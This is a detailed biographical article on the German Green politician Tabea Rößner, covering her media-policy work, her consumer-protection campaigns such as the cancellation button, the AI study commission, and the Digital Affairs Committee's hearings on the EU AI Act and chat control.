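# Tabea Rößner: journalist, Green politician and chair of the Bundestag's Digital Affairs Committee

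## Journalism, the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate and media policy, 1986–2017

Tabea Rößner (born 1966 in Sassenberg, Westphalia) is a German journalist and politician who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, for Alliance 90/The Greens from 2009 to 2025. From December 2021 she chaired its Digital Affairs Committee, where members could question the government about the EU's AI Act while negotiations in Brussels were under way. In *Der Hausbesuch*, a portrait for the newspaper *taz*, Treblin (2026) sums up her four terms as work that strengthened consumer rights. That description fits the later years best, since in her first two terms she dealt mostly with broadcasters, newspapers and cables.

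### Seats, groups and committees

German voters have two votes in a federal election. The first is for a candidate in one of 299 constituencies. The second is for a party's ranked list of candidates in their state, and it largely decides how many seats each party gets. A party that clears the 5 per cent threshold but wins few constituencies therefore fills almost all its seats from its state lists.

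Members of parliament from the same party form a parliamentary group (*Fraktion*), which has its own offices and working groups. The group sends members to the committees, decides which of them speak in the chamber and tables most of the motions. For each policy field it has a spokesperson, a member of parliament rather than a press officer, who works out the group's position. Committees examine bills before the final vote and can hold public hearings, where invited experts answer members' questions. Each group has a coordinator (*Obfrau* or *Obmann*) who leads its members in each committee.

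Rößner spent both of these terms in opposition. Opposition groups rarely get their own bills passed, but they can put alternatives on record, force debates and submit written questions that ministers must answer. Most of the work described below is of this kind.

Broadcasting in Germany is largely a matter for the states, because the Basic Law, the country's constitution, leaves them every power it does not give to the federation. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a federal television channel on that ground in 1961, and the states then founded ZDF, the second national public channel, by a treaty among themselves. They still use treaties to reform public broadcasting, and only the sixteen states are parties to the most recent example cited here, Land Hessen's *Siebter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025). So a Bundestag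 member with a media brief has no vote on how ZDF works. She can vote on copyright, competition and telecommunications law, which are federal, and can take a case to the Constitutional Court if enough colleagues join her.

### Newsrooms and the state party

Rößner joined the Greens in 1986. She studied musicology, art history and media studies in Cologne and Frankfurt, and in 1989 interned with the composer Andrew Culver in New York. From 1991 to 2009 she worked as a freelance journalist for Hessischer Rundfunk (the public broadcaster in Hesse), the commercial channel RTL, and Mainz-based ZDF. Her last post there was duty and planning editor, according to *Tabea Rößner*, a speaker profile for the 2017 re:publica digital conference in Berlin. An editor in that job runs the shift and checks items before broadcast.

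Rößner's main party office was co-chair of the Greens in Rhineland-Palatinate, which she held with Manfred Seibel from 2001 to 2006. The party won seats in the state parliament in 2001 with 5.2 per cent of the vote, but fell to 4.6 per cent in March 2006 and lost them all. It did not return to the state parliament until 2011, so it had no members there when Rößner entered the Bundestag in 2009.

Rößner entered the Bundestag in 2009 on the Greens' list for Rhineland-Palatinate. Short biographies sometimes describe her as "representing Mainz", which wrongly suggests that she won the constituency. The only constituency the Greens won that year was Hans-Christian Ströbele's in Berlin, and it was again their only one in 2013, when Rößner was elected for the second time.

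She joined the Committee on Cultural Affairs and Media and stayed until 2017. By then, re:publica listed her as the Green parliamentary group's coordinator on that committee and its spokesperson for media, creative industries and digital infrastructure. It also listed her as a substitute member of the committees for transport and digital infrastructure and for economic affairs.

### Party influence at ZDF

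A few weeks after Rößner left ZDF for the Bundestag, the channel became the subject of a constitutional dispute. ZDF has two supervisory bodies. The television council, with delegates from the states, parties, churches, unions and other associations, oversees programmes and elects the director-general. The smaller administrative council oversees the budget and must approve the top editorial appointments. In November 2009 the administrative council refused to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, whom the director-general had proposed to keep. *Causa Brender*, in the trade magazine W&V, reported that the Christian Democrats (CDU) dominated the council and that Roland Koch, the CDU premier of Hesse, had openly opposed Brender before the vote. Critics objected that heads of government sat on a board that could remove the boss of the journalists who covered them.

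The Green group in the Bundestag announced that it would seek an abstract judicial review of the ZDF treaty. In this procedure, a government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members asks the Constitutional Court to test a law without a concrete case; *Bundestag und Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025) lists past examples. The Greens had 68 of the Bundestag's 622 members and needed 156 signatures. Even if all 76 members of the Left had signed, they would have been twelve short. Grüne Hessen (2009), the party's group in the Hessian state parliament, appealed to Social Democrats (SPD), Free Democrats (FDP) and the Left in the Bundestag to help reach the required number.

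The SPD would not commit itself. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2010) wanted the states to renegotiate the treaty, and expected that to be much quicker than years in court. But the state premiers failed to agree on 25 March 2010. Bron (2010) reported in *Rhineland-Palatinate Prime Minister Planning Application to Check Constitutionality of ZDF State Treaty* that Kurt Beck, the SPD premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, then announced an application of his own. State governments need no quorum to apply. The court eventually decided a case brought by Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion recalled on the day of the judgment, rather than one from the Bundestag.

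On 25 March 2014, the judges declared several parts of the treaty unconstitutional. They ruled that politicians, officials and others close to the state may fill at most a third of the seats in each body, and they barred governments from any decisive influence over who fills the rest. The Rundfunkkommission der Länder, the states' joint commission on broadcasting, also listed requirements on diversity, on members' independence from instructions and on openness in the councils' work.

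In January 2015 the premiers circulated a draft treaty that again gave the other two-thirds of the seats on the television council, those for interest groups, to a fixed set of organisations. Rößner called for an independent commission to work out criteria for those seats. The civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union endorsed her idea in *Verbändeanhörung zum neuen ZDF-Staatsvertrag*. In *Änderung des ZDF-Staatsvertrages*, it added that the draft gave churches too many seats and atheist organisations none, and that a fixed allocation shut out the small groups the court had wanted to let in.

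Her argument had some force, because if premiers write the list, governments still choose which parts of society may supervise the broadcaster, even when their own seats are capped. But a commission would help only if somebody other than the premiers appointed it. The states kept the allocation of seats in the treaty. Rößner took up the issue of political control of media supervision again after 2017, in a case about Saarland's media law.

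### The press publishers' right

Copyright is federal law, so Rößner could vote in the Bundestag on how it applied to newspapers. In November 2012 the coalition government of CDU/CSU and FDP introduced a bill to give press publishers a *Leistungsschutzrecht*, an ancillary right that protects an investment rather than a creative work. Under the bill, only the publisher could make its articles available online for commercial purposes for one year after publication. Search engines and news aggregators would need a licence, and the hope was that they would pay for it. The government's stated aim, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Siebenten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Urheberrechtsgesetzes* (2012), was that publishers should be no worse off online than other intermediaries of creative work. The plan was soon nicknamed the "Google Tax". Rosati's *The German 'Google Tax' law* (2013) used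 the nickname and described the plan as a way to recoup revenue that publishers had lost to the web.

On 20 February 2013 the culture and media committee heard experts on the future of the press. The attendance list in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Kultur und Medien, 80. Sitzung* (2013) shows Rößner as a full member. Six days later the Greens had prepared a motion for a resolution, which asks the Bundestag to take a position alongside a bill without changing the bill's wording. Thirteen members signed it, Rößner first, and submitted it on behalf of the whole group, so it is best read as group policy in the field she was responsible for.

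In *Entschließungsantrag* (2013), Rößner, von Notz and colleagues acknowledged that newspaper publishers were in financial trouble but argued that search engines had not caused it. Daily newspapers' advertising revenue had dropped from about €6.6 billion in 2000 to €3.5 billion in 2011. The *Financial Times Deutschland* had just closed, and the *Frankfurter Rundschau* was insolvent. Search engines, they said, brought publishers' sites between 30 and 60 per cent of their visits, and advertising income with them. Any publisher that objected could already block search engines with a setting on its own site.

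Their main prediction was that the right to forbid use would earn publishers money only if Google wanted to buy permission. If Google declined, it could drop the publishers from its index, and they would lose the visitors it sent them. Small publishers would fare worst because they have no legal department to bargain with a company of that size. The law would also reward whoever produced a lot of simple material that ranks well in searches, rather than the journalism it was meant to protect.

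Other objections were about the drafting:

- Links and quotations were supposed to stay free, but the government's explanatory notes leaned on a Federal Court of Justice ruling about music sampling (*Metall auf Metall*) that protects even tiny fragments. A headline might need a licence.
- A freelancer who sold one text to several newspapers could set off several separate rights over identical wording, and a search engine would have to tell them apart.
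- Publishers would get an exclusive right of a kind that the journalists who wrote the articles would not.

As alternatives, Rößner and colleagues asked for a round table on paying for journalism, a permanent database on the media market, and a study of foundations or funds for expensive investigations and local online reporting. The database was needed because the government had stopped the official press statistics in 1996, and since then nobody could say for certain how many editorially independent daily newspapers Germany had. They ruled out direct subsidies, as in France or Austria, because the constitution requires the press to keep its distance from the state, the same principle that was at stake at ZDF. Money would have to pass through an independent body. They did not say how much money would be provided or by whom, which makes this the least developed part of the motion.

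Rößner spoke in the final debate, according to the Bundestag's plenary record. On 1 March 2013 the coalition passed the ancillary copyright law for press publishers with its own majority. The SPD also opposed it, though on somewhat different grounds. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Schwarz-gelbes Leistungsschutzrecht ist der falsche Weg* called the publishers' concern justified at its core and blamed the coalition for discrediting it. The German journalists' association thought the bill did too little for authors. The law took effect on 1 August 2013.

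Events supported the prediction about bargaining power. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines for publishers demanding payment through the collecting society VG Media. VG Media then gave Google a free licence, so Google did not have to drop any publishers from its index.

In July 2014 Rößner, von Notz and colleagues used *Verschärfung und Evaluation des 2013 eingeführten Leistungsschutzrechtes für Presseverlage* (2014) to question the new CDU/CSU–SPD government about its plans for the law. Rößner was also the first Green named on a joint bill with the Left to repeal it. The legal affairs committee held a public hearing on the bill in March 2015, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 44. Sitzung* (2015) records. The repeal failed, but in September 2019 the European Court of Justice made the law unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European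 Commission of it beforehand. The 2013 motion had raised doubts about the law's compatibility with EU rules, but for a different reason, the ban on making online services monitor everything they carry. By 2019, however, the EU had adopted its own press publishers' right, so Rößner's opposition to such a right had failed.

### Broadband

The dispute over digital infrastructure was more about money and construction than rights. In 2009 the federal government had promised that three-quarters of households would be able to get 50 megabits per second by 2014. At the end of 2015 the figure was 70.1 per cent. Rößner, Haßelmann and colleagues collected these figures in a July 2016 motion, *Entschließungsantrag* (2016), which again listed Rößner first. Its figures for fibre were worse, with coverage in 2014 at 4.4 per cent of German households, against an EU average of 18.7 per cent. In the countryside,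 coverage was 0.8 per cent, against an EU average of 5.8 per cent.

The DigiNetzG bill was meant to make building networks cheaper by reducing the need for digging. It gave telecoms firms a claim to use existing ducts, including those of utilities, and provided for laying new ducts or fibre whenever a publicly funded road was open anyway. Rößner and colleagues did not object to the idea, but they thought it would save much less than the government expected, partly because power and water networks do not follow the routes a fibre network needs.

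The Greens also saw a loophole in the law. The owner of a duct could refuse a competitor access by offering wholesale capacity on its own network instead. Deutsche Telekom, the former state monopoly, owned most of the ducts and cables and already had to sell such capacity, so it could refuse nearly every request and prevent competitors from building their own networks. The Greens wanted this ground for refusal removed. They also wanted firms that saved money under the law to be required to open their new lines to rivals in return. They opposed making towns bury fibre that had no operator, because telecoms companies might then wait for the towns to do the work.

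The larger dispute was over technology. The government's subsidy scheme gave firms little reward for exceeding 50 megabits per second, a speed they could often reach by upgrading old copper lines. The Greens wanted fibre in 75 per cent of households by 2021 and at least 50 megabits per second for the rest. They estimated that nationwide fibre would cost about €45 billion, or €3 billion a year until 2030. The federal government would have raised €10 billion of this by transferring its Telekom shares to the state development bank KfW. The shares would have stayed in public hands, and the money would have gone into regional networks.

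The motion's figures do not fully support its target. At €3 billion a year from 2016, Germany would have spent €18 billion by the end of 2021, or 40 per cent of the full cost, while the motion called for reaching 75 per cent of households by then. That could have been enough, since the most remote homes cost far more to connect, but the signatories gave no separate estimate for the cheaper three-quarters. The government never adopted the target. At the end of 2024, according to BREKO (2025), an association of fibre companies, fibre ran past 48.8 per cent of homes, businesses and public offices in Germany, and 24.5 per cent were connected.

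## Consumer protection, network policy and the AI study commission, 2017–2021

After the September 2017 election, the Greens negotiated with the CDU/CSU and FDP to form a government, but the FDP walked out in November. The CDU/CSU and SPD then renewed their coalition, leaving Rößner in opposition for a third term. Her main field had been media policy, but she now worked chiefly on consumer protection for the Green parliamentary group and headed its working group on digital policy.

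Rößner joined the Committee on Legal Affairs and Consumer Protection in 2017 but kept a place on the Committee on Cultural Affairs and Media, although short biographies usually say she left it. In her annual report to party members, Rößner (2020) wrote as a member of the culture committee and expected it to discuss her motion on reforming public broadcasting before the end of that year. She did not say whether she was a full member or a substitute. A substitute's seat is more likely, since it would fit both accounts.

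### The cancellation button

Since 2012, German online traders have had to label their order buttons to show that clicking them costs money. There was no similar rule for ending a contract, and a customer could take out a newspaper subscription or mobile phone contract in a minute but need much longer to find out how to cancel it.

*Mit einem Klick* (Rößner, Rottmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why email had not solved this. Since 2016 a company's standard terms could no longer require anything stricter than text form, which includes email. But a cancellation counts only once it reaches the company, and the customer has to prove that it did. A sent email does not prove this, and a letter does so only if the customer pays for registered post. There was also some doubt about which address to use, because courts and lawyers did not always accept the one in a website's legal notice as valid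 for cancellations.

Rößner had commissioned a study of her own. According to her 2021 report, it found that companies insisted on signed letters or confirmation by telephone, and that some customers gave up. She quoted no figures from the study, so it is unclear from her account how common these obstacles were.

In October 2019 Rößner asked the government in writing about cancelling online, and it replied that it saw no need to legislate. The Greens' motion is dated 10 December 2019, and the Bundestag printed it the following March. Rößner nicknamed it "Klick rein, klick raus" (click in, click out). She and her colleagues wanted a cancellation button wherever a customer could sign up with an order button. They also wanted companies to name an email address for legal declarations, confirm receipt at once and offer secure communication, such as encrypted and signed emails. They asked for penalties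 without specifying any.

The coalition's bill on fair consumer contracts reached the Bundestag in early 2021 without a cancellation button. The SPD-led justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz) then drafted extra clauses for the bill in its *Änderungsvorschlag zu dem Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*. CDU/CSU and SPD passed the amended bill in June 2021, and the button became compulsory on 1 July 2022 for both old and new contracts.

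The law requires websites that sell subscriptions or other continuing contracts to consumers to show a button with wording such as "cancel contracts here", which customers can use without logging in. This button opens a page where customers enter their name, the contract and the date they want it to end. A second button, "cancel now", sends the notice. The company must immediately confirm electronically what it received, when it received it and when the contract ends. If a company has no proper button, its customers may cancel at any time without a notice period. That penalty is better than anything in the Greens' motion, because customers can use it without going to a regulator. The law exempts websites for financial services and contracts that legally require a stricter form of cancellation, such as leases.

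Rößner called the law a great success and referred to "my green cancellation button". Bündnis 90/Die Grünen also claimed credit in an amendment to a party programme, which described the button as "proposed and demanded by us". Neither is an independent source, so the order of events is better evidence. The government rejected legislation in answer to a question from Rößner, she tabled a detailed proposal, and about a year and a half later the coalition enacted its central idea, including the automatic confirmation. This shows that she was an early and persistent advocate of the button, but not that she changed the coalition's mind, since ministers could have got the idea from consumer organisations or from the success of the order button. She also slightly exaggerated the time involved when she said she had brought the idea to the Bundestag "years ago".

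### Contract terms, telephone selling and repairs

Rößner thought the rest of the law did not go far enough. The Greens wanted to cut the maximum initial contract term from two years to one, and automatic renewals from a year to a month. They also wanted contracts made by telephone or on the doorstep to bind customers only after written confirmation.

The coalition kept the two-year first term but changed the rules on renewals. For contracts made from March 2022, a customer whose first term has run out can leave with a month's notice. The coalition also required companies to keep proof that people had agreed to advertising calls, and required most household electricity and gas contracts to be in text form. Other contracts made by telephone remained valid without confirmation. Rößner's complaint that the coalition had "simply ignored" her demands is fair for the first term and most telephone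 sales, but too harsh on renewals, where customers got roughly what the Greens had asked for. The coalition had announced its own plans on contract terms in March 2019, so the renewal change was hardly a concession to the Greens.

She had less success with repairs. Germany produced 19.4 kilograms of electronic waste per person a year, according to her 2020 report, partly because manufacturers stopped supplying software updates for devices that still worked. Her motion *Elektroschrott vermeiden – Recht auf Reparatur* called for binding design rules to make devices more durable and easier to repair and recycle. She tried again in 2021, when Germany had to adopt new EU rules on the sale of goods, and cited an EU survey in which 77 per cent of respondents preferred repair to replacement. The coalition rejected both attempts. It did introduce the duty to provide updates required by the EU rules,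 which addressed one cause of the waste but did not create a right to have broken devices repaired.

The EU adopted a right to repair in 2024, after the Bundestag had rejected the idea. Manufacturers of certain products, including washing machines and smartphones, must now repair them at a reasonable price even after the seller's liability has ended. Member states had until 31 July 2026 to apply the rules.

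When the government let organisers of concerts and other events cancelled during the pandemic issue vouchers instead of refunds, Rößner proposed making the vouchers voluntary. Failing that, the Greens wanted to exempt people with little money, such as pupils, students and trainees. The coalition accepted neither proposal.

### The AI study commission

In June 2018 the Bundestag decided to set up a study commission on artificial intelligence. A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) brings together members of parliament and outside experts to report on a long-term question, but it cannot pass laws or instruct the government. According to *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (Röspel, 2018), the commission first met on 27 September 2018, and half its members were politicians and half were experts.

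Rößner was one of the Green politicians on the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz, which Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired. The commission split into project groups, and its staffing list names Rößner as a full member, with the policy researcher Stefan Heumann as deputy.

The Greens set out their own position in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Christmann, Janecek and colleagues, 2018) while the commission was starting work. They wanted AI developed on the basis of European values and for the good of society and the environment. Rößner was the third named signatory, after Anna Christmann and Dieter Janecek. The same three headed a written question about the government's AI strategy, which the federal government answered in February 2019 (Bundesregierung, 2019). So Rößner helped shape the group's AI policy, but the order of names suggests that Christmann and Janecek led on it. On the cancellation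 button, Rößner's name came first.

According to Röspel (2020) in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, the commission's 38 politicians and experts delivered about 800 pages after two years of work. Its project groups had published provisional summaries in September 2020. In *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz, 2020), the members advised lawmakers to concentrate on the essential conditions and help those who write more specific rules to act for themselves, because AI was changing too fast and had too many uses for detailed legislation. At the time, only 6 per cent of German companies used AI, and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to.

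The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz devoted a project group to journalism, Rößner's old profession. Its members agreed in *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020) that people must be able to find the work of publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on every network, and they recommended permanent efforts to improve people's skills in dealing with digital news. The first recommendation is harder to carry out than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which outlets count as quality media. If politicians decide, they gain the kind of influence over the press that Rößner had opposed at ZDF.

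The president of Bitkom, the digital industry's association, praised the final report as a reference work of lasting value (Bitkom 2020). In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly *Jungle World*, Hoffmann (2020) found no convincing answers in the report to the questions that AI raises for journalism, for example through programs that write articles and algorithms that choose what readers see.

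Rößner concluded that people must always be at the centre. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, used nearly the same phrase in *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, adding that AI must serve people and not the other way round. Greens and Christian Democrats could both accept this principle, but it leaves difficult choices open, such as which decisions a machine may never take and who is liable when it makes a mistake. Rößner did ask for regulation, and hoped that the government would act on the recommendations.

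The Greens had already raised that worry halfway through the commission's work. In a question printed with the federal government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christmann and others argued that a study commission has an effect only if the government examines its recommendations and acts on them quickly.

### The Corona-Warn-App, upload filters and platforms

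During the first lockdown in spring 2020, Rößner coordinated her working group's paper on digital responses to the pandemic. Much of it concerned the planned contact-tracing app. The government at first favoured collecting contact data on a central server, but switched to a decentralised design in April after researchers and digital-rights groups objected. Phones running the Corona-Warn-App, released in June 2020, exchanged changing random codes over Bluetooth, and each phone checked locally whether it had been near somebody who later reported a positive test. The developers published the source code.

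Rößner credited the intense public debate for the app's privacy protection and free software. This claim is more careful than the one she made about the button, and more convincing, since the Greens were one voice among many. She added that the systems connected to the app still needed to go digital quickly.

The longest dispute in this field was over copyright. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large platforms such as YouTube are liable for works that users upload without permission, unless the platforms have tried to get a licence and made best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Critics expected platforms to rely on upload filters, which compare every upload with a database and block matches. The filters can recognise a song or a film scene, but they cannot reliably tell whether the use is a parody or a lawful quotation.

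The Greens published a legal opinion on alternatives in early 2020. Rößner wanted a balance between users and rightholders, and later described the reform as one of the biggest challenges of the term. The law the coalition passed in May 2021 limits automatic blocking without ending it. Short extracts, such as up to 15 seconds of a film or a piece of music, usually stay online while the platform examines a complaint, provided the user has taken less than half of the work and combined it with other material. But a platform normally needs recognition software to measure how much of a work an upload contains. The same reform restored the press publishers' right to German law, this time under the EU directive, despite the Greens' campaign against the 2013 version.

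The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, raised a similar problem for all kinds of content. Weak rules would leave illegal content online, while heavy penalties might lead companies to delete lawful posts to be safe. Rößner, who followed the debates on the proposal as head of the working group, called this a balancing act. She also took part in a public expert discussion about binding standards for companies like Google. Germany took up the details of enforcement only after the EU had adopted the regulation.

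Rößner was disappointed again on broadband. The Greens asked for a legal right to fast internet and fixed compensation for customers whose connection was too slow. In April 2021 the Bundestag created a right to a basic connection, but the government later set the minimum download speed at only 10 megabits per second.

### The Saarland media law

Rößner also returned to the question of political control over media supervision, this time in private broadcasting. Germany's 14 state media authorities license private broadcasters and check that they obey the law. In Saarland, the state parliament elected the authority's director.

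*Die Bestimmung des § 58 des Saarländischen Mediengesetzes* (Dörr 2020), a legal opinion for the Greens in the Bundestag, described how this had worked in practice. The previous director left in September 2019 to become mayor of Saarbrücken. In October the CDU group in the state parliament nominated one of its own members, almost a month before the authority advertised the post. The deputy director also applied but, unlike the CDU candidate, was not invited to speak to a parliamentary group. Parliament elected the CDU's candidate, Ruth Meyer, on 15 January 2020, after the three-month deadline. It elected her for a full seven years, although the law provided only for the rest of the old term, to April 2023.

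The deputy director went to court and lost. The administrative court acknowledged weighty objections to the procedure and thought it worth discussing whether a body drawn from different parts of society should choose the director, as in Rhineland-Palatinate. But it did not find the rule obviously unconstitutional. Dörr complained that the judges had given no reasons for this and had not discussed the ZDF judgment of 2014.

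In that judgment, the Constitutional Court had treated the power to approve an editor-in-chief as indirect influence on programmes, and had held that parties in parliament, like governments, may be tempted to use broadcasting for their own ends. Dörr applied the same reasoning to a regulator whose director takes decisions that affect programmes. The Saarland law did require a two-thirds majority, which normally forces parties to agree on a candidate, but the CDU and SPD governed together and had two-thirds of the seats between them. An absolute majority was also enough if nobody had won by a month before the old term ended, or if there was only one candidate.

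On 22 June 2021 Dörr (2021), in *Antrag gemäß Art. 93 Abs.1 Nr. 2 Grundgesetz*, applied for an abstract judicial review on behalf of 213 members of the Bundestag (80 from the FDP, 67 Greens and 66 from the Left). The application needed 178 members, and the Greens and the Left would have fallen well short without the FDP. Besides the election rule, the applicants challenged parliament's power to dismiss a director early at the request of the authority's media council. Constitutional courts in Saxony and Baden-Württemberg had taken a more generous view of parliament's role, so Dörr argued as a fallback that the election rule failed even their tests.

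Rößner wrote that she had initiated the case and that her group, the Left and the FDP had supported her. The application does not show who started it, because it lists the signatories alphabetically, but the Greens had earlier obtained an opinion from the same lawyer, which fits her account.

In November 2021 she was still waiting for a judgment, and the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022) listed the case as pending the following March. The state parliament later removed the disputed rule. *Comprehensive revision of Saarland media law* (Braun, 2023) reported that, under the law passed on 17 October 2023, the independent media council chooses the director. Council members sent by the parliamentary groups lost their votes. The law also names types of organisation that may send members, rather than particular organisations, as the old one did. This is somewhat closer to the more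 open selection Rößner had wanted at ZDF.

The applicants got the change they wanted, but the lawsuit may not have caused it. Braun gave greater political independence as the reason and did not mention the case. Saarland was by then the last state whose parliament appointed the director. The Landesmedienanstalt Saarland's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2025) shows Meyer still in office. The 2023 law, amended in May 2026, still applied that July, when the Landesmedienanstalt Saarland (2026) published new rules of procedure under it.

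### Mainz and Strasbourg

In 2019 Rößner ran for mayor of Mainz as the Green candidate. She came third in the first round in October and missed the run-off. Michael Ebling, the SPD incumbent, won the run-off on 10 November against Nino Haase, an independent with CDU support (Landeshauptstadt Mainz, *OB-Wahl 2019 Stichwahl*, 2019). Rößner stayed in the Bundestag.

She also served part-time in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) in Strasbourg, to which national parliaments send some of their own members. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. PACE's *Ms Tabea RÖSSNER* lists her as a German substitute from 22 January 2018 to 22 June 2025. Throughout that period she was an alternate on the assembly's culture, science, education and media committee, first for Axel Schäfer of the SPD and from January 2022 for Nicole Höchst of the far-right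 AfD. An alternate can take the full member's place at a meeting but does not have to follow that member's politics. Rößner belonged to the assembly's group of Socialists, Democrats and Greens.

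## Chairing the Digital Affairs Committee, 2021 to mid-2023

After the September 2021 election, the Greens formed a government with the SPD and FDP, and Rößner was in the governing majority for the first time since she entered the Bundestag. During the coalition talks, she sat in the working group on culture and media. The coalition agreement promised legal certainty for non-profit journalism and a review of ways to support the press. Both promises resemble ideas in the 2013 motion by Rößner and colleagues, but three parties negotiated the agreement, so the promises may not have come from her.

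In December 2021 the Greens nominated her to chair the Digital Affairs Committee. The parliamentary groups divide the committee chairs by size, and the Greens received four of 25, according to the Bundestag's *Besetzung des Ausschussvorsitzes*. The groups usually accept each other's candidates, but that month the other groups voted down the AfD's.

### The committee and its chair

The Bundestag had first set up a Committee on the Digital Agenda in 2014. From 2017 to 2021, the committee's subjects included data protection, rights to use data and the internet of things, according to the Bundestag's review of its work. But the committee mostly advised other committees. For each bill or EU proposal, the Bundestag names one lead committee, which recommends to the full house how to vote. The other committees only send the lead committee their opinions.

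The new committee led on more files, including the AI Act, but still shared digital policy with older and larger committees. In February 2023, for example, it only advised the economic affairs committee on the government's start-up strategy and the education committee on a report on research and innovation, according to the Bundestag's agenda (2023). Copyright, one of Rößner's main subjects in the previous term, stayed with the legal affairs committee.

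A chair calls the committee's sittings, draws up the agenda, gives members the floor, carries out the committee's decisions and represents it to the outside world. Her colleagues can overrule her on most of this. A majority can change the agenda, and she has to call a sitting if a single parliamentary group asks for one. She has one vote, which in Rößner's case was one of 34. The groups, rather than the chair, propose witnesses for public hearings and agree on a written list of questions.

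The committee's influence on EU law was also limited, because the Bundestag has no vote on EU regulations. The German government negotiates them in the Council, where the member states' governments meet. The Bundestag can adopt an opinion that the government must take into account and can question ministers about their work in Brussels, and hearings prepared members to do both.

### The AI Act as the Commission proposed it

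The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The rules would cover companies anywhere in the world that sold AI systems in the EU, and the duties depended on the use:

- The Commission wanted to ban harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of children's or disabled people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities (rating people by their behaviour or character, with unfair consequences) and live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Police could still have used it to search for missing children, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes.
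- High-risk systems would have to meet detailed requirements. They included safety components in products that already needed outside testing, such as medical devices, and a list of uses in recruitment, education, credit, policing, border control and the courts.
- Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be recognisable as artificial.
- All other AI would face no new duties.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider would have to assess the risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Most providers could then certify their own compliance. The definition of AI was broad, covering statistical methods as well as machine learning.

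### Competitiveness and blockchain, September 2022

The committee held a public hearing on the proposed AI Act on 26 September 2022. The title page of the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) lists Rößner as chair, but her deputy, Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, presided and gave the introduction. Sabine Grützmacher and Tobias Bacherle asked the questions for the Greens. Rößner did not speak, so the hearing shows what the committee learned about the proposal but not what she thought of it.

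Members wanted to know how many systems the law would affect. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who spoke for the German AI association, expected close to 100 per cent to be classed as high-risk. He said even a Google search could count, because somebody might suffer psychological harm from the result. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose member companies test cars, lifts and other technical products, put the share at 5 to 15 per cent. Bühler's figure fits the proposal much better, since a system was high-risk only if it was part of a regulated product or had a listed use, and web search met neither condition. Glauner's point about data was stronger, because the first draft demanded complete, error-free training data, which hardly any developer could have supplied.

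The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser asked Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, whether the draft made his firm more or less competitive. Andrulis said it made his firm less competitive, because large American companies could hire whole teams to write documentation, while a small firm had to take people away from research. He would have preferred a short list of forbidden uses and freedom for everything else. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, replied in effect that American and Chinese firms would have to meet the same standards if they wanted to sell in Europe. Her reply answers the complaint about unequal rules within the EU market but not the one about cost, because a fixed expense is a greater burden for a small company than for Google, even if both have to pay it.

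Muller based her case for regulation largely on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system wrongly marked tens of thousands of people as possible fraudsters. She accepted that officials have prejudices too, but argued that a system can apply one person's prejudice to everybody.

The witnesses also disagreed about who should check high-risk systems. Bühler wanted independent tests for all of them and compared self-assessment to children marking their own dictations. Oliver Suchy of the trade union federation DGB saw little point in creating a high-risk class if providers did the checks themselves. Glauner warned that testing would bring income to some and burden small firms. TÜV companies would have earned money from compulsory tests, but that does not make Bühler's argument about conflicts of interest wrong.

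The most politically awkward question for the coalition came from Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left. The SPD, Greens and FDP had promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public places through EU law, and she asked whether the draft did that. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, thought it did not, because the ban covered only live recognition by the police and had exceptions. A transport company could still identify passengers, and the police could still identify demonstrators afterwards from recordings. She also objected to a national security exemption that governments were discussing in the Council, because the term was vague and might let authorities avoid the bans altogether.

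Domscheit-Berg had learned through a written question that federal authorities used AI in 86 cases and had applied a risk-class model in only one. Angela Müller wanted every public authority to assess how its use of AI affected fundamental rights and to enter each use in a public register.

Blockchain, the other subject in the hearing's title, took up little time. The technologist Jürgen Geuter said it had no serious overlap with AI. He called it a slow database that still had no worthwhile use after 13 years, and nobody defended it.

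### Chat control

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against the sexual abuse of children online. Providers of messaging and hosting services would have to assess whether offenders could misuse their services and take precautions. If these were not enough, an authority could obtain a detection order. The provider would then have to search its users' messages and files for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse the child.

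End-to-end encryption makes this difficult because only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the messages. A provider could comply only by scanning content on the device, before encryption or after decryption. Opponents called the whole plan "chat control". The committee used that name for a hearing it held on its own initiative on 1 March 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023).

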